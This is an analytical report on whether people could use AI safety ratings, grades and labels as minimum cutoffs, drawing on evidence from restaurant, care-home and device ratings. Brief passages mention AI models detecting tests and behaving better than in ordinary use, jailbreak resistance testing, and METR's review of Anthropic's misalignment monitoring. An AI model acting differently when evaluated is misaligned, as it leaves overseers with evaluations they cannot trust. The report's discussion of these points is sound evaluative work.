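It is hard to tell from car sales whether buyers use crash-test ratings as cutoffs. A car's rating often changes when the manufacturer redesigns it, so buyers may be responding to the new design or price instead. In the United States, most new models that the government tests get four or five stars overall, so a buyer who insists on four stars rules out few cars, and the rule would have little visible effect on sales. Many buyers also reject a brand before they compare its cars on safety, as they did with Buick.

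Nutrition labels give better evidence on whether bad marks count for more than good ones. Many packaged foods in the UK carry "traffic light" labels, which show red, amber or green for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt. Peter Scarborough and colleagues (2015), in *Reds are more important than greens*, showed supermarket shoppers pairs of labels and asked which food was healthier. Red lights influenced their answers more than green ones did.

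Red lights counted for more than green ones, but green lights still helped a food, so shoppers were allowing some compensation rather than excluding every food with a red light. They were also judging only which food was healthier and did not have to give up taste or a low price. The result resembles the earlier finding on household chemicals, where consumers gave more weight to increases in risk than to decreases. A single "high risk" mark on an AI report card might similarly outweigh a "low risk" mark elsewhere without ruling the product out.

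Of these products, connected devices such as smart cameras and speakers are the most like AI assistants. They run software and collect personal data, and buyers cannot see how secure they are. Shane Johnson and colleagues (2020) ran a choice experiment on security labels for such devices and found that people would pay more for a device with a label. Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) studied which security and privacy features most affect how risky people think a device is and how willing they are to buy it.

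A later study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. The premium was largest for a device that stored their data online without identifying them, and smallest for one with a second identity check at login, mainly because they found the check inconvenient. Convenience offset security in this case, as a compensatory rule would allow. However, a positive average premium doesn't show whether some participants would have refused the less secure device at any price.

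Government schemes for connected devices suit different choice rules. Singapore's scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels, so buyers can rank devices as well as set a minimum. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for a voluntary mark that a device either has or lacks. Buyers can use that mark to eliminate devices, but not to compare two that both have it. Since April 2024, UK law has required connected consumer products to meet basic security standards, including a ban on default passwords shared across devices, so buyers don't have to apply that minimum themselves.

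### How far these results carry over to AI products

Connected devices resemble AI products in having hidden software risks, but the device experiments mainly measured how much extra people would pay, so they provide less evidence about cutoffs than the hygiene survey, which asked directly about refusal. Restaurants are less like AI products. Diners can find another restaurant within minutes and may fall ill within days if they choose badly, whereas a user of an AI product may never learn that it caused harm. A poor grade for catastrophic risk also concerns people other than the user.

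Poor ratings did not drive most customers away in studies that measured behaviour or purchase intentions. A restaurant in Los Angeles with a B earned about 5% less than it would have with an A, one-star care homes lost about 8% of their market share, and purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants on Yelp fell by 12%, or about 20% with an alert. These measures are not directly comparable, but as a rough starting point, an AI product with a visible poor rating might lose between 5% and 20% of its users, even if a large majority say in surveys that they would refuse it. The loss could be smaller, because most of these ratings appeared where people were choosing, while AI ratings usually appear on the rater's own website.

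| Market | Type of evidence | Shape of response | Closeness to AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK food hygiene | What people say they would do | Largest fall between 3 and 2; almost everyone refuses 1 and 0 | Moderate: clear grades, but alternatives are easy to find |
| Los Angeles restaurants | Revenue | Step between A and B; no clear difference between B and C | Moderate: real spending, but customers see the grade at the door |
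| San Francisco restaurants | What people say they would pay | Even fall across the scale | Moderate: similar to safety scores out of 100 |
| San Francisco restaurants on Yelp | Purchase intentions | Lower for poor scores; shape across the scale unknown | Fairly close: people see the rating online while choosing |
| US care homes | Admissions and market share | Gains from an extra star, but none at the low end | Partial: people often choose for someone else, but cannot easily go without |
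| Cars | Sales, which also reflect redesigns | Unclear | Low: expensive, rare purchases with mostly high ratings |
| Food labels | Judgments of which food is healthier | Red counts for more than green | Partial: several marks on one label, but no purchase |
| Connected devices | Choice experiments, one with money at stake | People pay more for better security; share who refuse unclear | Closest: hidden software and privacy risks |

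## What AI safety ratings give a user to apply a minimum to

A diner who refuses any restaurant rated below 3 needs only the number on the door. Someone choosing an AI assistant in late 2026 can find a letter grade for the company, a test result for the model and a risk level for the product, and an assistant that passes on one may fail on another. To apply a minimum, the user has to know what each rating covers and which level counts as failing, but most AI ratings don't specify a failing level.

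### Companies, models and products

A model is the trained system that generates answers. A product is what people open on their phones, including its settings, filters and parental controls, so one model can run several products that differ in safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It is a collection of settings and safeguards that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, not a separate app or model, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains. A parent can't tell from a grade for OpenAI as a company whether those safeguards work.

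Several ratings cover companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) for specialists and the general public. SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks, using a method that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, scores how much companies disclose about their main models.

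Other organisations test the models themselves. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, grades chat models through AILuminate, a scheme it offers to developers, purchasers and policymakers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December 2026 to help users and decision-makers choose among models. Only the Youth AI Safety Institute rates products as children and teenagers encounter them, and it writes mainly for families and educators.

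| Source | What it covers | Scale | How the parts become one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Companies | A+ to F | Average of six domains |
| SaferAI | Companies' safety plans | Percentage | 65 weighted criteria |
| Stanford CRFM | Companies' disclosures | 0 to 100 | Points added up |
| MLCommons | Chat models | Poor to Excellent | Share of unsafe answers, mostly compared with a reference |
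| Artificial Analysis | Models | Index score | Five tests combined |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Products | Minimal to Unacceptable Risk | Judgment, with severe harms decisive |
| System cards | Models or products | None | No overall result |

### Cutoffs on a company's average grade

For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, from safety benchmarks to protection for whistleblowers. They gave each company a letter grade in up to six domains and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The Future of Life Institute then converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

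The table shows the overall results and the grades in two of the domains. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers preparations for extreme risks from future AI systems.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
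| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

A user who refuses only companies with an F keeps six of the nine. One who insists on a C or better keeps three, and one who insists on a B or better keeps none and has only the outside option. Each of these minimums is defensible by analogy with school grades, but the index has no pass mark that would favour one over the others.

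Small differences in score can also decide who passes. The published grades fit a rule that gives each company the highest grade whose value its score reaches. Under that rule, Google DeepMind earned its C, worth 2.0, by 0.01. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, and one had marked the company a full letter lower in one domain, its overall score would have fallen by 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.024, and it would have failed a minimum of C. OpenAI missed a C+, worth 2.3, by 0.02, so a user with that minimum would keep only Anthropic. A difference of 0.02 would hardly affect the choice of a user who weighed safety against price.

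Averaging also lets strengths offset weaknesses. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 20/6, or 3.33, which is a B+. A user who required an overall grade of at least B would accept this company even if they cared a lot about extreme risks.

If each company instead received the grade of its weakest domain, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would disappear, because both have a D+ in existential safety. Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six an F. A user who ruled out only companies with an F would then have three left instead of six, and no company would reach a C.

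The drawback of this stricter scoring by weakest domain is that it ranks the companies only on their preparations for extreme risks, because existential safety is the lowest grade, or tied for the lowest, at all nine. A parent worried about what a chatbot might tell a teenager may care more about current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C- for current harms and Meta gets a D-, although Meta is well ahead of both overall. A parent who requires at least a D+ would therefore accept Meta and reject Z.ai using the overall grade, but do the opposite using the current harms grade.

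Even the grade for current harms covers a whole company and combines the safety of answers with privacy and military contracts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The scores may be more useful for deciding which company to support than for deciding which app to install.

### A bottom level that works as a warning

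The Youth AI Safety Institute assesses products against eight principles, such as keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. It places each harm it documents on a grid of severity and likelihood. Likelihood has five levels: unlikely, infrequent, occasional, probable and expected.

| Consequence | Rating if the harm is unlikely | Rating if the harm is expected | Likelihood at which the rating becomes "Unacceptable" |
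|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minimal | Low | None |
| Limited | Minimal | Moderate | None |
| Considerable | Low | High | None |
| Significant | Moderate | Unacceptable | Probable |
| Severe | High | Unacceptable | Infrequent |

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's grid, a lower likelihood of a given harm can partly make up for a worse consequence. A probable harm with considerable consequences gets the same "High" as an unlikely but severe one. But a severe harm is always rated at least "High", and a negligible one is never rated above "Low". Good results elsewhere cannot offset a severe harm that occurs often enough. The institute says its researchers and advisers use judgment rather than deriving ratings mechanically from the grid.

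The Institute treats five kinds of severe harm as Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and encouraging beliefs detached from reality. Even here, a product can miss one in twenty clear crisis disclosures and still pass, because the current minimum for detecting them is 95%.

The rating of ChatGPT for Teens shows how much this minimum matters. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it. Of these, 390 were about mental health, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of those called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The Institute's testers then checked what ChatGPT offered in reply to those 201.

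| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed the 95% minimum on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and impaired reality, which covers psychosis and mania. On suicide and self-harm, it offered some resource 88% of the time before and after the launch. Under the Institute's method, such a failure makes the rating for child safety "Unacceptable".

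ChatGPT generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused explicit sexual role-play. Clinical reviewers judged much of what it told teenagers in a crisis to be sound. These strengths could not offset the missed referrals. The share of eating-disorder replies that offered a resource rose from 78% to 83%, but this did not help either, because both figures are below 95%.

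Refusing to average probably changed the overall level. ChatGPT was "Unacceptable" on two principles, "High" on four and "Moderate" on two. If the levels count from 1 for "Minimal" to 5 for "Unacceptable", the average is

(2 × 5 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 4

which corresponds to "High". A parent who refuses only products with the worst rating would have kept ChatGPT under an average and drops it under the actual method.

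OpenAI does not believe that the assessment's tests accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice, according to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026). Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour each, without triggering an alert to parents. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it kept its conclusion.

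OpenAI also told Fried that its own larger-scale data show an increase in how often under-18s were shown hotline information during the period. The Institute measured a fall, but even with an increase, the rate could still be below 95%. If OpenAI is right about the alerts, the Institute might have to reconsider its "Unacceptable" rating for keeping parents involved, but the missed crisis referrals would remain. OpenAI and the Institute also disagree about what counts as a failure. Teenagers can leave the tutoring mode during study hours their parents have set, which the Institute counts as a weakness and OpenAI says is intentional.

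### What a parent's minimum leaves

Few products remain when a user applies the Institute's warning to the whole market. The table combines the latest assessments on the Youth AI Safety Institute home page with earlier ones listed on Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page.

| Product | Risk level |
|---|---|
| Claude | Moderate |
| Gemini with teen protections | High |
| Gemini for under-13s | High |
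| ChatGPT | Unacceptable |
| Google Search's AI features | Unacceptable |
| Grok | Unacceptable |
| Meta AI | Unacceptable |

A parent who rejects only "Unacceptable" products can still choose Claude or either of the two versions of Gemini. A minimum of "Moderate" leaves only Claude, which the Institute describes as an assistant for adults. A minimum of "Low" excludes every product on this list. Even a fairly relaxed minimum can therefore leave a fifteen-year-old without a general chatbot.

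The same minimum would have left parents more options two years earlier. In August 2024 Common Sense Media rated Claude "minimal risk" and the teen version of Gemini "low risk", according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). The products have changed since then, and the testing now includes longer crisis conversations and separate checks for severe harms, so a worse rating doesn't prove that a product became more dangerous. A parent who still wants "Low" must either give up chatbots or, as Simon would have expected, relax the minimum.

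A level may not mean the same thing for every type of product either. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes three kinds of review on its *AI Risk Assessments* page and holds products designed for children and classrooms to the highest standard. AI teaching assistants and Claude are both rated "Moderate", but a school can't conclude from this that they are equally risky.

Switching raters can also reverse a user's decision. OpenAI has the second-highest score in the AI Safety Index, so it passes a cutoff of C, but the Institute gives its main product the worst possible rating. Both ratings can be right, because the Index compares companies on governance and catastrophic risk, while the Institute assesses what happens when a child uses the product. A user who consults both has to decide which of these matters before setting any minimum. Requiring at least a C from the Index and a rating better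 than "Unacceptable" from the Institute leaves only Claude and Gemini.

### Grades that depend on other models

Only the top of AILuminate's five grades has a fixed threshold, although their plain names make them look well suited to a cutoff. The standard test uses about 12,000 private prompts in each language, covering twelve categories of hazard, and an automated evaluator counts the answers that violate the safety standard. MLCommons grades a model "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are violations. The other grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. A model is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference system, "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many.

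A minimum of "Good" is therefore a minimum relative to other models. According to MLCommons, the reference combines two of the safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If this reference and a chatbot both give violating answers 2% of the time, the chatbot is rated "Good". If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot has twice the reference's rate and becomes "Fair". A school that requires "Good" would then have to drop the chatbot even though it had not changed.

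This may be what the school wants, because the requirement gets stricter as chatbots get safer. But unlike a fixed maximum rate, it does not limit how often pupils see a harmful answer. If the reference were very unsafe, a chatbot rated "Good" could be unsafe too.

The grades currently exclude few well-known models. In the first published results, listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated "Very Good" and GPT-4o "Good", and developers have since replaced both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that several frontier models received one of these two grades under normal use, and that every model tested was less safe when people tried to break its safeguards. Users cannot set a minimum for resistance to such attacks, because MLCommons has released its test of them only as a draft, without naming the models.

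AILuminate also tests single questions and answers, so a model could earn a high grade and still respond badly an hour into a conversation about self-harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute tests cases like this.

The Artificial Analysis index is also hard to apply a safety minimum to, because it measures both how well models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. A low score could mean that a model helps with dangerous requests or that it refuses too many harmless ones. A cautious parent might reject the first model but accept the second, while a minimum on the combined score would exclude both.

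### Scores for plans and disclosure

SaferAI's ratings and the Foundation Model Transparency Index are further from what most users want to know. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Because the result is a weighted total, detail in one area can make up for vagueness in another. Such a percentage measures a company's commitments, which the company could fail to keep.

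The scores have also been low. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%, and no company was rated better than "weak". A user who treated "weak" as failing would rule out every company, but could still use the scores to rank them. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute used SaferAI's criteria for the safety frameworks domain of its own ratings, so a company that meets a minimum on both has partly been judged on the same criteria twice.

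*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, measures how much developers disclose. Stanford CRFM scored 13 companies, and their mean score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from a year earlier. The researchers had raised the standard for several indicators, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition.

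A minimum transparency score is not a safety minimum, because a company can be open about a dangerous model or secretive about a safe one. It can still help a user who wants to rule out companies that publish too little for others to examine them. Such a user should also check which model was scored. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases each company's score on one flagship model, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 or Grok 3. The companies behind these three have since released newer models.

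### System cards have no passing grade

A system card, usually published when a model is released, reports many separate results, often in different units, but no overall grade. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a similar form, with separate percentages for hazards such as help with chemical weapons and cheating on tasks, but an outside company runs the tests.

A parent who applies a minimum to system cards has to pick a test and a passing result, then check whether the developers ran comparable tests. Suppose one developer reports that its model responded properly to 99% of messages about self-harm, and another reports 96%. The second developer may have used longer and harder conversations, so a cutoff of 97% could exclude the safer model.

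Requiring a model to pass every test is a poor rule because it penalizes developers that report more tests. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing five tests but only a 36% chance of passing twenty. Real test results are not independent, which makes the effect smaller but does not reverse it.

Sometimes the result a parent needs is missing. The Youth AI Safety Institute credits OpenAI for committing to include evaluations for under-18s in its system cards, but it found no published safety data for individual features of ChatGPT for Teens. A parent who would accept the product only if, say, nine in ten serious disclosures led to an alert has no figure to compare with that minimum.

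People who choose for an organisation are better placed to use system cards. A school district or a hospital can have a specialist pick three or four relevant tests, set a passing result for each and write these requirements into its purchasing rules. Raters also interpret system cards for the public. The AI Safety Index used them as evidence for its grades, but some of its indicators reward thorough testing rather than reassuring results, so a company that looks hard for dangerous abilities and reports finding them could score higher on those indicators.

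### Labels that would set the minimum for the user

Some proposals would give users a simpler label. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago, recommends a voluntary scheme modelled on American film ratings. Developers would submit products to an independent body, which could award labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Such a label is an aspect in Tversky's sense, so a parent could eliminate every chatbot that lacks the "child-safe" label without deciding what score is good enough.

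A voluntary label has the same weakness as the optional grade cards in Los Angeles. Developers whose products would fail have little reason to apply, and a parent cannot tell whether an unlabelled product would fail or its developer has not applied yet. A strict parent could reject all unlabelled products, but if few developers took part, that would exclude many safe ones.

In *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels*, Judd and McGregor of the Digital Safety Research Institute object to a single label for everyone, because it could encourage blind trust and because the risk depends on who is using the system. Diet advice that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Judd and McGregor propose labels that draw on the same automated tests but combine the results differently for different users, so a parent might see a warning that an office worker does not. The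 labels would be more accurate for each person, but users would find it harder to share a common minimum, and developers would lose the clear target that a shared minimum provides.

Both schemes are proposals, and neither depends on a law that makes labels compulsory. Under the ProMarket proposal, developers would choose whether to take part, and existing consumer-protection law would be used to punish false ratings. Some lawmakers have instead restricted products or required reporting. Illinois has banned certain forms of AI therapy, which takes the decision away from users. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation builds companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements, which gives the public more documents but no minimum to apply. The Youth AI Safety Institute observes that there is no broadly accepted standard for what "safe" AI means, so any official label would first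 need agreement on where to set the minimum.

Until such a standard exists, the format of a rating largely determines who sets the minimum. When the Institute calls a product an "Unacceptable Risk", a parent can use that label as a cutoff without knowing anything about crisis referrals. The UK hygiene survey gives some reason to think that many would. A reader of the AI Safety Index has to decide whether a C is good enough, and a reader of a system card has to choose both the test and the pass mark. Most people will probably not set their own minimum, so they are more likely to use an average grade to rank companies, and to ignore a system card unless someone else turns it into a grade or a warning.

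## What happens to a minimum when the rating cannot be checked

A parent who treats "Unacceptable Risk" as a cutoff relies on the rater to have measured the risk correctly, and few parents could check. Parents can compare prices before subscribing and will know within a week or two whether a chatbot explains algebra well, but they may never find out how it would answer a teenager in a crisis.

Economists call a quality like this a credence attribute, because buyers cannot check it even after using the product. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that it extended an earlier classification, which included search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before purchase, and experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they discover by consuming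 them. For a chatbot, price is roughly a search attribute, skill at algebra an experience attribute, and behaviour in a crisis a credence attribute.

Users notice some safety problems themselves, such as an insulting answer, but serious failures can be too rare for one household to observe. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one out of 10,000 conversations, a household has about a 90% chance of seeing none in 1,000 conversations.

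### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 chatbots are safe for teenagers and 100 are not. An accurate test and a lenient test both pass 95 of the safe ones. The accurate test also passes 5 of the unsafe ones, and the lenient test passes 70 of them.

| | Accurate test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe chatbots that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Unsafe chatbots that pass | 5 | 70 |
| Chance that a chatbot is safe if it passes | 95% | 58% |
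| Chance that a chatbot is safe if it fails | 5% | 14% |

The general formula is

P(safe | pass) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)u]

Here p is the share of chatbots that are safe, s is the share of safe chatbots that pass, and u is the share of unsafe ones that pass. For the lenient test, this gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.35), or 58%.

A parent who wants to be 90% sure that a chatbot is safe can accept one that has passed the accurate test. A pass on the lenient test raises the chance of safety only from 50% to 58%, so it should not settle the choice. But a parent who follows a lexicographic rule and puts "passed a safety test" first would choose a chatbot that passed the lenient test over a far more capable untested one.

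Failing the lenient test is much stronger evidence than passing it, because few safe chatbots fail. With an overly strict test, a pass is the stronger evidence. If the test passes 30% of safe chatbots and 5% of unsafe ones, a pass raises the chance of safety to 86%, while a failure lowers it only to 42%. Users therefore need to know whether a rater tends to be too lenient or too strict, as well as how often it errs.

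A product that passes is also less likely to be safe when fewer products are safe overall. If one chatbot in ten is safe, a chatbot that passes the accurate test has a 68% chance of being safe, and one that passes the lenient test has a 13% chance. AI models may also detect when they are being tested and behave better than in ordinary use, which would make a test more lenient than it looks.

### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

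These figures assume that the tester examines every product. With a voluntary seal, companies decide whether to apply, and those with the most to hide may be the most eager to do so. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He blamed certifiers for issuing seals without checking sites thoroughly.

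The lenient test can produce the same result. Suppose 40 of the 100 safe chatbots and 80 of the 100 unsafe ones apply for a seal. The test passes 38 of the safe applicants and 56 of the unsafe ones, so only 40% of the chatbots with a seal are safe, compared with 58% of those without one. A parent who eliminates every chatbot without the seal is left with the more dangerous group.

A voluntary "child-safe" label for chatbots could have this problem if the certifier checked little. A thorough test would prevent this. With the same applicants, it would pass 38 safe chatbots and 4 unsafe ones, so about 90% of the labeled chatbots would be safe.

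### Whether people relax their minimums for doubtful ratings

Huber and Klein (1991), in *Adapting Cutoffs to the Choice Environment*, found that consumers set stricter cutoffs on an attribute when information about it was more reliable. This supports the prediction that users will set looser minimums for AI ratings they doubt, but we can't infer from it how much looser.

A looser minimum is not always the sensible response. Suppose chatbots average 60 on a safety score that is only half reliable, in the sense that the best estimate of a chatbot's true safety lies halfway between its score and the average. A parent who wants an estimated true safety of at least 50 can accept a score of 40. A parent who wants at least 70 should insist on a score of 80. In general,

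required score = average + (minimum − average) / reliability

where reliability runs from just above 0 to 1. Doubt about the score should therefore make an undemanding parent more lenient and a demanding parent stricter. If the demanding parent instead relaxes the required score from 70 to 60, they will accept chatbots that are probably only average.

The best cutoff also depends on how much effort it takes to evaluate the options that pass. *A Theory of Cutoff Formation Under Imperfect Information* analyses a person who screens options with an imperfect indicator and then evaluates the remaining ones more accurately. A better indicator should make the cutoff stricter when this further evaluation takes little effort, but looser when it takes a lot. Trying a chatbot is easy, but this mostly reveals its ability. Evaluating its safety can take thousands of prompts, so for most parents a less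 reliable rating is a reason to set a stricter minimum. Huber and Klein's finding suggests people will do the opposite.

The same paper compares a minimum with a quota, where the person evaluates a fixed number of the highest-rated options. The quota is generally better, except when evaluation is prohibitively expensive or the person has a very good fallback. A school district with its own specialists could therefore rank products by a doubtful rating and test the top five. A parent who cannot run tests, and whose child would do fine without a chatbot, has more reason to set a minimum.

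Users may also struggle to judge how reliable a rating is. In Huber and Klein's study, people set stricter cutoffs when good qualities tended to occur together than when they conflicted, but only if the researchers told them about the relationship, not if they had to infer it from the options. Reliability may be just as hard to infer, and a letter grade does not show a margin of error. Judd and McGregor report that even expert raters frequently disagree about whether a particular chatbot conversation is safe.

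### What a missing rating reveals

In theory, users should assume the worst about a company that publishes no rating. Suppose six developers privately know that their products score 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15 for safety. If none publishes a score, users expect the average, 52.5. The developers with 90, 75 and 60 can do better by publishing. The three silent developers now average 30, so the one with 45 publishes as well. The last two average 22.5, so the developer with 30 publishes too, and only the one with 15 has nothing to gain by publishing.

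The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It holds only if developers know their scores and can publish them cheaply, and if users can trust what is published, notice when a score is missing, and draw the right conclusion. A user with any real minimum can then reject unrated products without knowing anything else about them.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a simple game. Some players had private information and chose whether to disclose it to other players, who then had to respond. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the responding players were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they received repeated feedback.

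Users of AI products are unlikely to get that feedback, because they rarely learn whether an unrated product was unsafe, so they could keep trusting products that don't disclose a rating. Similarly, far more British diners would eat at a restaurant awaiting inspection than at one rated 2. A VoxEU column about voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand non-disclosure.

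An experiment found that people assume an AI product without a trustworthiness label is close to the middle level. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 adults in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Three-quarters of the products had a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and the rest had none. Participants trusted products with higher levels more and were more willing to use them. They judged unlabelled products much like those labelled intermediate.

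If labels were voluntary and real buyers responded this way, a developer with a red label would gain by removing it. The experiment does not show how people would react if they knew a company had hidden a bad result, because Pfeuffer gave no reason for the missing labels. Pfeuffer argues that a label with several levels avoids the ambiguity of a missing certificate, because a poor product can still carry a red label.

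The participants also relied on labels they could not check. Pfeuffer told them that the levels reflected seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI, but not how the criteria were combined or where the thresholds were. The labels were assigned to the pictures at random. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust, and the labels did not change what participants thought of the brands.

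### How much a certificate changes people's minds

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, measured how people respond to a certificate that a product either has or lacks. In their survey, 302 Swiss adults each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations or route planning. They rated both uses out of 100 and then learned about a label that auditors award based on 35 criteria. Finally, they rated both uses again as if the AI had earned the label.

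| Average rating out of 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes use | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes use | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low-stakes use | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes use | 72 | 76 |

The certification label increased trust more when the stakes were higher, but people still trusted a certified AI for high-stakes uses less than an uncertified one for low-stakes uses. On average, then, they treated the label as one consideration among several. Part of the increase in trust may come from asking the same people twice, since no comparison group gave two ratings without seeing the label.

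The researchers also interviewed 12 people, who described something closer to a conjunctive rule. They saw the label's security and data protection criteria as minimum standards an AI must meet before they would consider using it. This is direct evidence that some people think about AI in terms of minimums, but the group was small, and people often break the minimums they state.

A certificate may also cover something other than what users care about. Only 55% of the survey participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Of the 12 interviewees, 11 indicated that the definition of "security" matched what they had in mind, but only two indicated this for "fair user interaction". Some wanted evidence of how accurate the AI was and worried that a label without it could lead to "blind trust". A user who sets a minimum for "fairness" could therefore accept a product that meets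 a different standard from the one they had in mind.

Certificates can also go out of date. The Swiss label lasts for three years, with two audits in that time, while a developer can change a chatbot at any point. Users cannot tell from the label whether the auditors examined the current version.

People disagree about who should do the checking. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies whose products they certify. In separate interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some people wanted a central body so that companies could not invent their own labels. Others saw value in inspecting the certification framework themselves.

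### How far AI raters can check

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information for its AI Safety Index. It says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

The institute sent a survey to all nine companies, and five answered. The four that did not, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also have the lowest overall scores. This fits the idea that companies with bad news stay silent, but silence can itself lower a score, because the index counts survey participation as an indicator and reviewers have less evidence about a company that does not reply.

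Raters can also have views that affect their grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models openly. If the reviewers are too harsh, their grades resemble the results of the overly strict test, and users have more reason to trust a good grade than a bad one.

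The Youth AI Safety Institute depends less on companies' claims because it tests products itself, but it takes money from industry, including the makers of some products it rates. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the Institute's funders and puts its annual budget at $20 million. The Institute says it has complete editorial independence. It shows companies its findings before publication and considers their factual corrections, but does not let them approve or edit the results.

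The Institute's ratings do not settle whether funding influences it. In May 2026 Hendrix listed the ratings from the Institute's parent organisation as "high risk" for OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 and "moderate risk" for Anthropic's Claude, although both products have links to funders. The Institute has since given ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable". Leniency towards funders would not explain a bad rating, so a user who suspects it has more reason to question Claude's rating than ChatGPT's, but ChatGPT's harsh rating does not prove that Claude's is sound.

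System cards and other company reports are the hardest to check, because the developer chooses what to publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone with access only to that version could not have discovered.

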